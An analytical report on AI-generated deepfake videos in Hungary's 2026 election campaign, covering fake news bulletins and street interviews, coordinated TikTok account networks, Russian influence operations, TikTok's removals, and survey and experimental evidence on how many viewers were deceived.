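The film could still frighten people who knew that it was fiction. Gulyás defended it by saying that more than a thousand people were killed or seriously injured in Ukraine every day and that the film showed "the reality of the war". The Hungarian children's rights coalition that Eurochild quotes objected that the film could cause children lasting fear. The coalition described the film as AI-made and did not accuse Fidesz of passing it off as real. Young children may also be the viewers least able to tell a staged death from a real one.

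A Facebook page called "Not our war" published similar stories before the Fidesz film came out. Lakmusz counted 12 AI-generated videos there, which had almost 800,000 plays by 20 February. In one, a bridegroom receives his ring and the picture cuts to him on the front line, where he sets off a hand grenade and dies. His widow then mourns in the church where they married. As with the Fidesz film, the editing makes it obvious that the story is constructed. The page's videos did not mention any party, so a viewer might not have recognised them as campaign material. Checking for signs of AI does not prevent this mistake, because a viewer can know that a video is not a real recording and still not notice that it is propaganda.

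### Six voters who did not exist

The fake street interviews came from the opposition side. Between 4 and 7 February 2026, the Facebook page of Ellenszél, an outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, posted six videos in which an interviewer asks Hungarians living abroad whether they will vote in the Hungarian election. They say they will, for Orbán or Fidesz, and every conversation ends in mocking laughter.

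By 10 March each of the six videos had between 141,000 and 330,000 views, for a total of between 1 million and 1.8 million. Judging by views, their combined audience was about as large as the execution film's. Demény and colleagues call the videos highly realistic but do not say whether they had AI labels.

The Democratic Coalition also campaigned against these citizens' voting rights on billboards. Lakmusz's *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar’s Trump moment* points out that the party exaggerated the growth in the number of registered voters abroad.

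A viewer who saw only one of the interviews would have had little reason to suspect it was fake. Street interviews are short and often badly filmed, and viewers don't expect to recognise the speaker. Many Hungarians abroad do support Fidesz, so that part was believable, although the contempt was invented. Someone who watched several of the videos was more likely to notice a problem, because real interviews would have included a few people who didn't intend to vote or who preferred another party. But Facebook shows posts one at a time, and many viewers may never have seen a second video.

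The National Resistance Movement, an ally of Fidesz, used the same format in a video in which an invented reporter interviews an invented person about the tax rise that Tisza would supposedly introduce. Telex found that Hungarian public television broadcast the interview in its news in September 2025 without telling viewers that it was AI-generated. Viewers had more reason to believe it there than on Facebook, because news programmes are supposed to check their footage.

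The closest counterpart on TikTok was a group of 17 channels, launched in March 2026, where AI-generated characters praised the government and criticised Tisza. EDMO puts their reach in the tens of thousands, much smaller than that of the Ellenszél videos.

### A source, a statement, an event and a public mood

The bulletins rely on viewers trusting a source that doesn't exist. The pension video attributes a false statement to Magyar. The execution film depicts an event mainly to persuade people that it could happen. The Ellenszél videos suggest a public mood in which Hungarians abroad back Orbán and laugh at people at home.

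Deception mattered most for the pension video, which was evidence of Tisza's plans only if Magyar had said the words himself. Once viewers learn that he didn't, they are left with Fidesz's claim about those plans, which the party could have made without a video. The fake could still leave an impression, but it gives them no good reason to believe the claim.

The bulletins would lose less of their effect if viewers knew they were fake. A viewer who realises that the newsreader is artificial has still seen real footage of Magyar looking annoyed, and may remember the diagnosis that went with it. The execution film would lose the least, because its caption already described the scene as imaginary and most viewers probably did not think it was real.

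A correction to the street interviews would have been accurate but not very effective. Even six genuine interviews would be almost worthless as evidence of what Hungarians abroad think, because an editor can pick six people who say whatever the editor wants. A viewer who has formed a general impression from them may keep it after learning that one speaker was invented, assuming that plenty of real people talk the same way. That impression is also hard to disprove because no single person can deny it on behalf of every Hungarian abroad, whereas Magyar could say publicly that he had never given the pension speech.

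Nobody tested these videos on a sample of Hungarian viewers alongside genuine footage, so it is unknown how many people each one deceived. The pension speech and the street interviews seem most likely to have fooled attentive viewers, since both show ordinary scenes and neither has a reported visual flaw. The bulletins had visible flaws and a badly exaggerated script, but many TikTok viewers may have watched them for only a few seconds. Detection software could have identified the newsreader as fake in that time, but viewers didn't have it.

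## The networks that posted the videos and TikTok's removals

Viewers would have seen nothing connecting BrüsszelÜzem, the account with the fake newsreader, to Hunywood, the one with the celebrities. NewsGuard and Lakmusz each concluded that accounts like these belonged to larger networks, but neither could establish who ran them. The view counts make it easy to overestimate how many people the accounts reached.

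### The two investigations

On 20 March 2026, NewsGuard described 34 anonymous TikTok accounts that had posted hundreds of AI-generated videos, with about 10 million views in total. Lee and Roache found that 22 of the accounts were created on the same two days in January. All 34 had AI-generated profile pictures or graphics with the Hungarian flag.

Many of the videos warned that Hungarian men could end up fighting in the war in Ukraine under Magyar. One account, whose name means "What if", depicted drag queens teaching children in schools under a Tisza government. The six fake bulletins and Hunywood's 13 celebrity videos together had 490,000 views, about 5% of the network's total. Lee and Roache don't say which videos received the other 95%, so the fakes they describe in most detail may not be typical of what viewers saw.

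Three weeks later, Lakmusz described a larger network, with at least 63 TikTok accounts, 17 Facebook pages and 3,000 videos. The videos all spread the governing party's messages. Lakmusz's English digest doesn't include their total views, so it is unclear whether this network also had a larger audience.

It is also unclear how many accounts appear in both investigations. Lee and Roache name only a few of the accounts they found, and the Lakmusz digest names none. Some overlap seems likely, because both investigations looked at anonymous TikTok accounts with AI-generated videos that helped Fidesz. But TikTok had banned at least some of the accounts NewsGuard found by 20 March, and Lakmusz may have counted their replacements. Adding the two figures to get 97 accounts would be a mistake, because some accounts may be counted twice.

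The 17 channels with AI-generated characters all launched in March. Their characters included an elderly professor, a football fan and a Magyar injected with "truth serum", according to Lakmusz's *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated*. Since 22 of NewsGuard's 34 accounts dated from January, at most 12 of them could have been among these channels.

### How investigators link accounts

Outsiders can't see who logs in to a TikTok account, so they look for similarities that would be unlikely if unconnected people ran the accounts.

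NewsGuard's best clue that the accounts were connected was their creation dates. Of the 34 accounts, 22 were opened within the same two days. If unconnected people had opened them at random over 100 days, fewer than one on average would date from any particular two-day period. A shared trigger could explain some of this clustering. Hungarian law requires the president to set the election date between 70 and 90 days before the vote, according to the *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026) from NMHH, the national media regulator. For a vote on 12 April, that meant an announcement between 12 January and 1 February, which might have prompted some Fidesz supporters to start posting. But it is unlikely to have prompted 22 of them to open anonymous accounts for AI-generated videos within two days.

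The accounts' matching ages would be a weaker clue if NewsGuard had found some of them by searching for accounts of the same age, because the search would then have produced part of the pattern. Lee and Roache don't describe how they found the accounts.

Profile pictures are weaker evidence, since a flag is an obvious choice for any political account. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence campaigns, describes a more distinctive match in *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026). Several accounts' pictures combined the Moldovan coat of arms with the label "Moldovan sovereigntists". DFRLab also found that "seeder" accounts published fake protest scenes, another type of account amplified them, and an influencer helped them reach people outside the network. Neither NewsGuard nor Lakmusz reports a similar division of labour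 in Hungary.

Lakmusz noticed that the videos in the network it examined were similar in length and that the accounts posted at a similar rate. Neither similarity alone is strong evidence that the accounts were coordinated. Many AI video tools produce clips of a few standard lengths, so unconnected people using the same tool could easily post videos of equal length. A similar posting rate would mean more if the accounts also posted at the same minutes of the day, but the digest has no information on this.

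The descriptions of some videos also contained similar warnings that the content was AI-generated. Lakmusz doesn't quote the warnings, so the similarity could be strong evidence, such as a shared odd phrase or spelling mistake, or weak evidence, such as a standard disclaimer.

Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a one in ten chance of matching in video length, the same chance of matching in posting rate and the same chance of having similar warnings. If the clues are independent, only one such pair in 1,000 will match on all three. If all three matches come from using the same app, as many as one pair in ten could.

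A one-in-1,000 chance also produces many matches on a large platform. Among 1,000 unrelated accounts there are about 500,000 possible pairs, so roughly 500 pairs would match on all three clues by coincidence. Coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for dozens of accounts that all resemble one another in this way, which is roughly what Lakmusz reported.

TikTok presumably has data on the devices and connections that people use to log in, so its statement that the NewsGuard accounts were part of a covert influence operation is the best evidence that they belonged together. But NewsGuard had sent TikTok only a sample of the 34 accounts, and TikTok did not publish the evidence behind its decision.

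### Who ran the accounts

Even proof that one group ran all the accounts would not show who that group was. NewsGuard said it could not definitively trace the campaign's origin, and Lakmusz also found it hard to tell who was behind the network it examined.

Lakmusz found some links to people close to the government. About half of the pages from its initial search followed a TikTok channel connected to a pro-government celebrity. They also followed a journalist at a pro-government newspaper who had trained at Megafon, a group that supports pro-government influencers. The journalist is probably the more useful clue, because many Fidesz supporters might follow a celebrity, but it would be odd for dozens of unconnected accounts to pick the same newspaper journalist.

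This is far from proof that either was involved. Anyone can follow a TikTok account without its owner's agreement, and an outsider posing as a group of Fidesz supporters would probably follow such people too. The other half of the pages apparently did not have these links.

Fidesz's other online activities make a domestic operator more plausible. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) describes how pro-government actors distributed AI-generated videos, often through allied organisations or covert pages. It also cites Telex's finding that about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles boosted Fidesz politicians' posts with coordinated likes. In October 2025, the party's social media expert, Magor Dukász, urged its "online fighters" to make many short videos. The TikTok networks would fit this strategy well, but nobody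 has shown that the party or its allies ran them.

Suspicion of Russia rests instead on two news reports. In March 2026 the investigative outlet VSquare reported that a three-man team under Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior aide to Vladimir Putin, had gone to Budapest to help Orbán. The Financial Times reported that the Kremlin had endorsed an interference plan by the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation that had run influence campaigns in several Western countries. EDMO's summary of these reports mentions no link between the anonymous TikTok accounts and either the team or the plan.

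On 10 March, Magyar accused Fidesz of preparing a smear campaign with Russian intelligence, mainly on TikTok, using methods already tested in Moldova. NewsGuard had earlier found 50 anonymous TikTok accounts attacking the pro-European candidate Maia Sandu before an election there. EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next?* (2026) notes that the methods of the network Lakmusz found resembled those of earlier operations with links to Russia. The resemblance does not prove Russian involvement, because anyone can open anonymous accounts and fill them with AI-generated videos.

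Botond Feledy, a Hungarian political scientist, suggested to NewsGuard that Russia might have made an emergency intervention in the last stage of the campaign because Fidesz was in a weak position. This doesn't fit the 34 accounts particularly well, because most were already about two months old when NewsGuard wrote about them. Feledy did not present evidence about who operated the accounts.

The Russian and Hungarian governments denied Russian interference. "You are most likely making mistaken conclusions based on fake [news]," Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told the Financial Times, while Orbán's government called the claims a "leftwing fake accusation". Peskov's statement appeared ten days before NewsGuard's report, so he cannot have been responding to its findings. Neither government answered NewsGuard's questions.

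Pro-Russian content doesn't show who ran a network either, because Fidesz's own campaign posted plenty of it. Official party accounts and pro-government media led the largest coordinated clusters of Kremlin-aligned content, according to Baltic News' *Study: Hungarians debunked Orbán’s propaganda faster than it could spread*. The study found that such messages spread mainly through Orbán's own campaign channels, not through a separate covert network.

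A Hungarian operator seems more likely than a Russian one, because the videos relied on domestic themes such as capped electricity prices and Magyar's temper, and the only specific links reported lead to pro-government figures in Hungary. But a foreign sponsor could have paid Hungarians to make the videos, and the evidence is too weak to accuse any particular organisation.

### The separate Russian operation

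Researchers found Russian operations aimed at the election, which readers of news coverage can easily confuse with the TikTok networks. One of these operations, Matryoshka, made fake reports with the logos of real companies, news outlets and civil society groups. Lee and Roache found five of its false claims within three days in March. Matryoshka claimed in a video with a Microsoft logo that Ukrainian hackers were attacking Hungarian banks and airports, and in another report it accused Zelensky of sending women to infect Hungarian men with HIV.

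NewsGuard found these claims on X and Telegram. Bot Blocker, a group that tracks Russian disinformation, told Lakmusz that Matryoshka also posted on TikTok, so the platform alone does not distinguish it from the pro-Fidesz networks. But Matryoshka typically hijacked real people's profiles and abandoned each one after a post or two, whereas the pro-Fidesz networks opened new accounts and posted on them repeatedly. The Matryoshka posts that EDMO describes were also all in English, an odd choice for addressing Hungarian voters.

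Most of Matryoshka's posts on X had around 100,000 views each. Bot Blocker thought most of these views were artificial, perhaps bought from click farms, where people or machines play videos for money. Lakmusz found no sign that the stories had reached a mass audience in Hungary. Lakmusz had itself received links to the videos in suspicious emails, probably from the operation. EDMO suggested that the operators may have wanted fact-checkers to publicise the videos and make the operation look more influential than it was.

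Storm-1516, another Russian group, worked mainly through fake news sites. Two of its articles reached around 100,000 users through Facebook ads. One accused a priest critical of Orbán of paedophilia, and the other accused a Tisza politician of recruiting Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. EDMO judged that the Russian operations had limited reach compared with domestic disinformation.

### What TikTok removed

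By 20 March, TikTok had reported removing four covert networks in four months. Shortly before the vote, it told The Record that it had acted against six since December. Most of the six favoured Fidesz, while some of the smaller ones criticised Fidesz and Orbán. If "some" means at least two, the split was four to two. The Record does not give the networks' sizes.

TikTok had also banned more than 300 accounts for impersonating candidates and elected officials. Accounts like BrüsszelÜzem were different because they didn't pretend to belong to a particular politician. The company also reported removing thousands of videos that broke its election rules.

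The operators soon returned to TikTok after the removals. TikTok told NewsGuard that the accounts in its sample belonged to an operation it had "previously disrupted", so the operators had either kept some accounts or opened new ones. Six of the 17 channels that Lakmusz was monitoring on 17 March had disappeared by the time it published its article. In April, Lakmusz reported that new TikTok accounts kept appearing as TikTok deleted old ones, while the network's Facebook pages stayed up almost without interruption.

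Replacing an account takes little effort, because the operator still has the videos and can upload them again. Losing the followers may not matter much either, since TikTok recommends videos to people who don't follow the account. Deletion stops a video from collecting more views on that account. But the number of removed networks is a poor measure of success, since the same people could have been behind more than one of them.

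Outsiders can't easily check TikTok's figures. Liberties, a Berlin-based civil liberties group, warns in its monitoring brief *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) that the platform's transparency tools are badly suited to independent research. The group looked mainly for hidden political advertising and found few documented cases on TikTok. It says this could mean that TikTok's enforcement worked, that few people tried to advertise there, or that researchers couldn't see what was happening. Liberties also mentions attempts to pay small influencers for political videos. A search for fake accounts would miss these videos because the influencers are real people using their own names.

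TikTok also began marking the profiles of pro-government outlets such as Origo, Mandiner and Magyar Nemzet as "Hungarian state-controlled media", according to Daily News Hungary's *TikTok now warns users of Hungarian government-related content*. The label gave viewers useful information about openly run accounts but could not help with anonymous ones, whose owners TikTok either didn't know or didn't name.

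TikTok has since added a tool for identifying deepfakes of public figures, as Euronews' *TikTok új deepfake-azonosító eszközzel védi közszereplőket a dezinformációtól* (2026) reported on 20 November. Such a tool might have caught a fake Jake Paul, but it would probably be less useful against an invented newsreader or a talking vegetable, because neither has a real person's face to compare.

### The 105 accounts that TikTok cleared

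*The Enforcement Gap*, a September 2026 report by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, says that Political Capital reported a suspected network of 105 accounts to TikTok for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. TikTok replied that it had detected no current violations. Its reporting system seemed to close the cases very quickly and later listed them as under further examination, but the researchers never learned what the examination involved.

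The 105 accounts came from a study of comments on Orbán's live broadcasts, not from another group of deepfake channels. The study was by the Romanian outlet Context and the company Qriton. For *CIB Analysis*, Biro, Timofte and colleagues collected 257,667 comments by 12,558 users from 19 broadcasts between 18 and 29 March. Some users had pasted identical text hundreds or thousands of times within a single broadcast. Biro and colleagues argue that the aim was to crowd out real discussion rather than persuade anyone.

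The evidence for coordination is the repeated text. The total number of comments is not suspicious in itself, since it averages about 21 per user, or roughly one per broadcast for someone who watched all 19.

TikTok might have had a defensible reason for leaving the accounts up. Members of the Fight Club, a private Fidesz Facebook group of about 60,000 supporters, received instructions on which posts to support. If real people had pasted the comments because a politician asked them to, the behaviour would have been coordinated but the accounts would have been genuine. TikTok would have had to examine the accounts closely to distinguish this from automation. It may have done so or may have dismissed the complaint without checking, and Voltsichina and colleagues reasonably object that its reply doesn't show which.

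They list TikTok's removal rate as 0%, compared with 73% for the 1,739 items that Political Capital reported to Meta. The gap is weaker evidence against TikTok than it seems, because TikTok's figure comes from a single referral about comments, while many of the items reported to Meta were advertisements, which are easier to judge one at a time. During the same period, TikTok was also banning accounts that posted AI-generated videos. Google's 0% is harder to excuse because Google left up all 15 reported ads, even though Meta had removed substantially identical ones.

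The Hungarian regulator, NMHH, could not have overruled TikTok because it had no authority to identify disinformation or to order platforms to remove content. Only the European Commission can enforce the largest platforms' duty under EU law to reduce risks to elections. Voltsichina and colleagues say that TikTok may also have broken a separate EU rule on handling complaints by not explaining its decision, and they want the Commission and national regulators to act on their findings.

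### What 10 million views means

Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters, so the 10 million views NewsGuard reported come to roughly 1.2 per voter. Views include repeat plays, so the average voter may not have seen any of the videos.

The number of viewers depends on the average number of plays per viewer. Nobody outside TikTok knows that average, so the averages below are invented.

| Average plays per viewer | Number of viewers | Share of registered voters, if all viewers were voters |
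|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | over 100% |
| 5 | 2 million | 25% |
| 20 | 500,000 | 6% |
| 50 | 200,000 | 2.5% |

Viewers almost certainly averaged more than one play each, since an average of one would require more viewers than Hungary has inhabitants. An average of 20 is plausible because the network had posted hundreds of videos over about two months, and TikTok tends to show people more of what they have already watched.

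The average can also hide large differences between viewers. If 300,000 people each accounted for 30 plays and another million for one play each, the total would again be 10 million. The audience would be 1.3 million, or 16% of registered voters if all of them could vote. But fewer than a quarter of those viewers would account for 90% of the plays, and the rest might have watched their one clip for only a few seconds.

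Some viewers were presumably under 18 or outside Hungary, and some views may not have come from interested people. In *18 éves, de már vásároltak tőle botfiókokat képviselőknek és megafonosoknak*, Német (2026) interviewed an 18-year-old who sold fake engagement on social media. One of his biggest clients had bought likes, followers and views for Megafon influencers' accounts. There is no evidence that anyone bought views for the 34 accounts in the NewsGuard report, but the practice existed in Hungarian politics.

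Figures for "reach", which count accounts instead of plays, are better but still need care. Voltsichina and colleagues found a Facebook ad aimed at a constituency with about 76,000 registered voters that had reached 158,687 accounts. Meta estimates where users are, and they may live elsewhere or be too young to vote. Adding up the reach of several ads also counts a person once for each ad they saw. For about €5,000, a Facebook profile with a Russian businessman's photo ran at least 34 ads shortly before the election. Liberties reports that at least 6.8 million users saw them, which would be more than 70% of Hungary's population, but the figure is probably the sum of each ad's reach.

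TikTok could remove most of this guesswork by disclosing how many Hungarian accounts played at least one of the network's videos. Its statements to NewsGuard and The Record did not include that number.

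## How many Hungarians said they were deceived

The pollster Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone for Political Capital between 23 and 26 March 2026, about two and a half weeks before the vote. Judging by their answers, roughly a quarter of Hungarian adults had believed a video and later learned that it was AI-generated or AI-altered. The survey measured what people remembered and how confident they felt, not how well they could spot a fake, and nobody tested the campaign's videos on a sample of Hungarians.

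### What people told Medián

Medián weighted the sample to match census figures for gender, age, education and type of settlement, according to Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal*, which contains the first results. Demény and colleagues published the answers about AI a few days later. The margins of error below come from the standard formula for a random sample, at 95% confidence.

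| Answer | Who answered | Result | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen political videos on social media that they thought were AI-made or AI-altered | All 1,000 | 73% | ±2.8 |
| Had at times been unsure whether a video was real | About 730 who had seen such videos | 52% | ±3.6 |
| Had believed a video and later learned it was AI-made or AI-altered | About 730 who had seen such videos | 37% | ±3.5 |
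| Thought they could spot such videos themselves | All 1,000 | 63% | ±3.0 |
| Thought the average user could spot them | All 1,000 | 14% | ±2.2 |
| Found such videos in politics entirely unacceptable | All 1,000 | 90% | ±1.9 |

Weighting makes the true margins a little wider. The margins account only for chance in who was sampled, not for bad memory or misunderstood questions.

Of the people who had seen such videos, 71% saw them at least fairly often, including 28% who saw them very often. Younger and better-educated people were more likely to have seen them, while gender and type of settlement made much less difference.

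The 73% can include Hungarians who never saw a deepfake. The most-played video that Demény and colleagues list is a cartoon that the National Resistance Movement posted on Facebook in October 2025, which got 28 million plays. Presumably nobody took it for a real recording, but someone who had seen only this cartoon could correctly answer yes.

The question also covered all social media, so the survey doesn't measure how many people TikTok videos deceived. Many respondents were probably thinking of Facebook, because the cartoon alone had almost three times as many plays as all the videos in NewsGuard's TikTok network combined.

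### Whether the 37% means all adults

Demény and colleagues in one place describe the 37% as a share of "respondents", which would normally mean everyone in the survey. The Hungarian edition of the study, *AI-alapú manipuláció* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), uses the same word. But the summary of the English edition gives the 37% in the same sentence as the 52%, which is explicitly a share of the people who had seen such videos.

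Political Capital's *Why state sponsored disinformation can fail*, a later analysis of Orbán's defeat, specifies that the figure is over a third "of those who encountered them". The institute commissioned the survey and should know who answered the question, so the 37% almost certainly refers to the roughly 730 people who had seen such videos. That is 27% of all adults (0.37 × 0.73), or between 24% and 30% with the margin of error. Hungary has about 8 million adults, so this is roughly 2 million people.

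This reading is slightly uncertain, because the later analysis wrongly describes the 73% from the same survey as a share of social media users, although Medián interviewed a sample of all adults. If the 37% referred to all respondents, about half of the people who had seen AI-generated political videos would have been fooled at some point.

According to the analysis, the videos misled over a third of the people who saw them and left "another 52%" uncertain. These figures come from separate questions, so adding them to get 89% would count anyone who said yes to both twice. Many people probably did, since discovering that one video was fake is a good reason to doubt the next. The share who said yes to at least one could be anywhere from 52% to 89% of those who had seen such videos, or 38% to 65% of all adults.

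### Deceptions that nobody discovered

People can report a deception only after they discover it, so someone who still believes that Magyar gave the pension speech would not have mentioned it to Medián. The survey is therefore worst at counting the most successful fakes. Discovery often depends on a correction, so the survey probably missed a larger share of the people fooled by the fake street interviews than of those fooled by the pension speech, which Magyar publicly denied.

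The 37% may leave out the most credulous viewers. Someone who took every AI-generated video for real would have told Medián that they had never seen one, and Medián would have counted them among the 27% who had not seen such videos rather than among those who had been fooled.

Other errors push the figure up. Some people will have wrongly concluded from a comment or a friend's remark that a genuine video was fake. In an experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some people who watched an unaltered video said it had been digitally altered. If Hungarian viewers made the same mistake, that would also have inflated the 73%.

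The question about being fooled, as Demény and colleagues report it, refers only to "a video" and sets no time limit, so someone who had once fallen for a clip of an animal doing something impossible could honestly say yes. Most people probably had politics in mind, since the other questions were about political videos, but some of the 27% may never have believed a fake from the campaign.

A yes can also cover very different experiences. Someone might have believed a clip for ten seconds, until they read the comments, or thought for months that Magyar planned to cut pensions.

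AI-generated videos have probably fooled well over 27% of Hungarians at least once, because people are likely to miss a deception more often than they imagine one. The share fooled by a campaign video is harder to guess. It could be lower than 27%, because some people were remembering other videos, or higher, because the best fakes went unnoticed.

### The gap between Tisza and Fidesz supporters

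Among Tisza supporters, 88% said they had seen political videos they thought were AI-made, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Demény and colleagues do not say how many supporters of each party were in the sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. With 400 Tisza and 250 Fidesz supporters, for example, the margin of error on the 35-point difference would be about 7 points.

One possible explanation is that fewer Fidesz supporters came across the videos. They are older on average, and older respondents were less likely to report seeing such videos, partly because fewer of them use social media. If 90% of Tisza supporters and 70% of Fidesz supporters used social media, the survey results would correspond to 98% of Tisza's users and 76% of Fidesz's, and the gap would shrink from 35 points to 22. These usage rates are invented, but the example shows that age could account for a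 good part of the difference.

It probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Most of the campaign's AI-generated videos favoured Fidesz, and several appeared on pages that Fidesz supporters are more likely to follow. The video of Ursula von der Leyen phoning Magyar got 1.8 million views on Orbán's page. Recommendation systems would also tend to show such videos to people who had watched similar ones. A Fidesz supporter who uses Facebook or TikTok should have seen at least as many of them as a Tisza supporter of the same age. If fewer Fidesz supporters report seeing them, some probably didn't realise the videos were AI-generated.

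Tisza supporters had more help in recognising the videos as fake. Krekó and colleagues note that independent online media had built a substantial audience despite government pressure. These outlets reported on the fakes, and Magyar publicly condemned some of them. Some Tisza supporters may have seen the execution film only because he had complained about it, in which case they could have learned from the same post that it was AI-generated.

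They also had a motive to be suspicious. A person who distrusts Fidesz may dismiss a genuine but flattering clip of Orbán as AI, and seeing a lot of AI-generated video could make this more likely. In a 100-person experiment in *Seeing is not believing*, people who first watched clips clearly disclosed as AI-generated became more doubtful about the human-made videos that followed. Some of the 88% may therefore be false alarms.

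The gap probably reflects differences in both exposure and recognition, in unknown proportions. Demény and colleagues themselves write of "encountering - or at least perceiving" such content. Comparing supporters of the same age who use social media equally often would remove much of the difference in exposure. Showing both groups the same real and fake clips would be better, because it would measure recognition directly.

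### Disapproval

Nine in ten respondents found the use of AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable, and only 3% found it somewhat acceptable or better. Most Fidesz supporters must have shared this disapproval. If they made up 30% of the sample, at least two-thirds of them found such videos entirely unacceptable, even if every respondent who did not was a Fidesz supporter.

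An earlier poll by the Publicus Institute had a similar result. Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election fraud* (2025) reports that 81% agreed that deceiving people with fake videos was election fraud, including 95% of opposition voters and 69% of Fidesz voters, and that 85% thought Hungary needed a law on AI in political campaigns. The fraud question mentioned deception, which invites disapproval, but "fraud" is also a much harsher verdict than "unacceptable".

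Political Capital later took the 90% as a sign that the videos were unlikely to have their intended effect. This inference is weak because people can object to a practice and still fall for it. A viewer who thinks a video is real has no reason to apply the objection. A Fidesz supporter might also have been thinking of the opposition's fakes.

Medián asked the same people whether they believed the message behind the war videos, that Ukraine was trying to draw Hungary into the war with help from the EU and NATO. According to the first release of the results, 62% rejected the claim, while 78% of Fidesz voters believed it at least to some extent. The published results do not show whether people who had been fooled by a video were more likely to believe the claim. That comparison could show a link between the two, but it would not prove that the videos had persuaded anyone.

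### Whether people overestimate themselves

Of the respondents, 63% thought they could recognise manipulated videos, but only 14% thought the average user could. Demény and colleagues conclude from this that respondents "tend to overestimate" their own ability.

These answers conflict. If 63% of Hungarians really can spot AI-generated videos, the average user can too, and most respondents were too pessimistic about other people. If the average user can't, many of the 63% were too optimistic about themselves. The survey can't show which is true, because Medián did not ask anyone to judge a video.

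The contrast is also weaker than it looks. Only a little over a third of respondents said that others can't filter out manipulated content, though the Hungarian edition describes this as the majority view. About half must have chosen the middle of the scale or had no opinion.

Confidence varied a lot by age, education and party. On a scale of one to five, people aged 18 to 29 rated their own ability at 4.3 on average, while people aged 65 and over rated theirs below 3. The average was 3.25 among people with only primary education and nearly 4 among those with more education. Tisza supporters rated themselves above 4 and Fidesz supporters 3.2. Some of these differences may be justified, since people who see more AI-generated video have more chances to learn what it looks like.

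### How well people do in experiments

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, measured both confidence and performance. In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips each of everyday scenes about health, the environment and entertainment. Half were human-made, and the researchers made the other half with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Before watching, the participants guessed how many clips they would judge correctly and how they would rank among 100 American adults.

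They expected to get 61.9% right and got 62.5%, when guessing would have given 50%, so as a group they did not overestimate their ability. But they did overestimate how they compared with other people, placing themselves 12.8 percentile points too high on average.

Many of the 63% in Hungary may likewise have judged themselves fairly and been too pessimistic about everyone else. However, Xue and colleagues calculated each person's true rank among the other participants, whom they had recruited online. If people who take part in online studies are better at this than the average American, some of the high rankings were correct.

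Although participants' expectations were accurate on average, the lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence among the weakest judges and underconfidence among the strongest.

Luck probably explains much of this pattern. If all participants had been equally skilled, chance alone would have given their scores on 18 clips a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 14 points. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore probably unlucky as well as unskilled, and would have scored closer to their own predictions on a longer test.

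Some of the other studies that Xue and colleagues cite found that people overestimated their ability to spot deepfakes, but in another, 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% were underconfident.

The evidence on age is also mixed. Older participants in the American experiment scored lower but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. Older Hungarians did rate themselves much lower than young ones, so they may not share this overconfidence. *Gen Z's Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You'd Expect* (Dozier, 2026) describes a poll in which young people were the overconfident ones. It is unknown whether young Hungarians' ability matches their self-rating of 4.3.

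Accuracy also depends heavily on the method used to make the fake. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, again without sound, and let them replay each clip as often as they liked. Participants were right 60% of the time. They spotted 79% of the clips in which AI animated a still image, but only 49% of those in which it extended the edges of real footage and 43% of those it generated from a text description alone.

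They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated. They therefore did very poorly on the text-generated clips, which they called AI-generated only 7 percentage points more often than the real ones. For all the AI-generated clips together, the gap was 21 points, close to the 25 points in the American experiment.

On average, participants called fewer than half of the clips AI-generated, which seems to contradict Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers were biased towards assuming videos were synthetic. The conclusion does hold for real footage of nature, more than half of which participants took for AI.

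The text-generated clips are probably the most relevant to Hungary, because Sarfraz and colleagues made them with Google's Veo 3 and the makers of the Fidesz execution film also used Google's AI models. But the 43% comes from only six clips, and people do much better on easier material. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each and were right 75.3% of the time. Obvious changes of visual style were among the easiest fakes to spot.

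None of these results applies directly to the Hungarian campaign. The participants in all three experiments knew they were looking for fakes, unlike most people scrolling through TikTok. The clips in the American experiment and in *Synthetic Realities* were silent, so viewers could not listen for clues. Those clips also contained few, if any, political claims that viewers could have judged for plausibility.

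If Hungarians would do about as well as the Americans, whether they overestimate themselves depends on what they meant by being able to recognise these videos. They were probably right if they meant they could do better than guessing, but probably wrong if they meant they would rarely miss a fake, because the Americans missed 38% of the fakes even when they were looking for them.

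## Whether an AI label makes a fake video harmless

Hunywood's celebrity clips carried AI labels and BrüsszelÜzem's fake bulletins did not. Both drew views, but the accounts differed in too many other ways for their view counts to show whether labels put people off. A label may matter more once someone is watching, if it stops them from relying on what the video shows, but in experiments warnings only partly prevent this.

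### What TikTok required and what it banned

During the campaign, TikTok required a clear label on any video in which AI or editing realistically depicted people or scenes. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks platforms' rules, recorded the clause, which also bans AI-generated content that "misleads about matters of public importance or that harms individuals". Labeling a video does not exempt it from the ban. According to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*, the company states that some AI-generated content can be harmful even when labeled.

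This wording dates from September 2025. TikTok's previous guidelines (2024) specifically named fake authoritative sources, fake crisis events and false depictions of public figures in certain contexts. At least two of these remained in the guidelines as Demény and colleagues described them in April 2026: content that pretends to come from an authoritative source and content that misrepresents a public figure's actions. They also found it hard to tell what the ban covered. TikTok's examples of election misinformation concern the vote itself, such as false information that could keep people from voting, rather than false claims about a candidate.

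Hunywood followed the labelling rule but probably broke the ban, since its clips showed real celebrities taking sides in an election that none of them had publicly commented on. However, the wording was vague enough that TikTok could have excused the clips as jokes.

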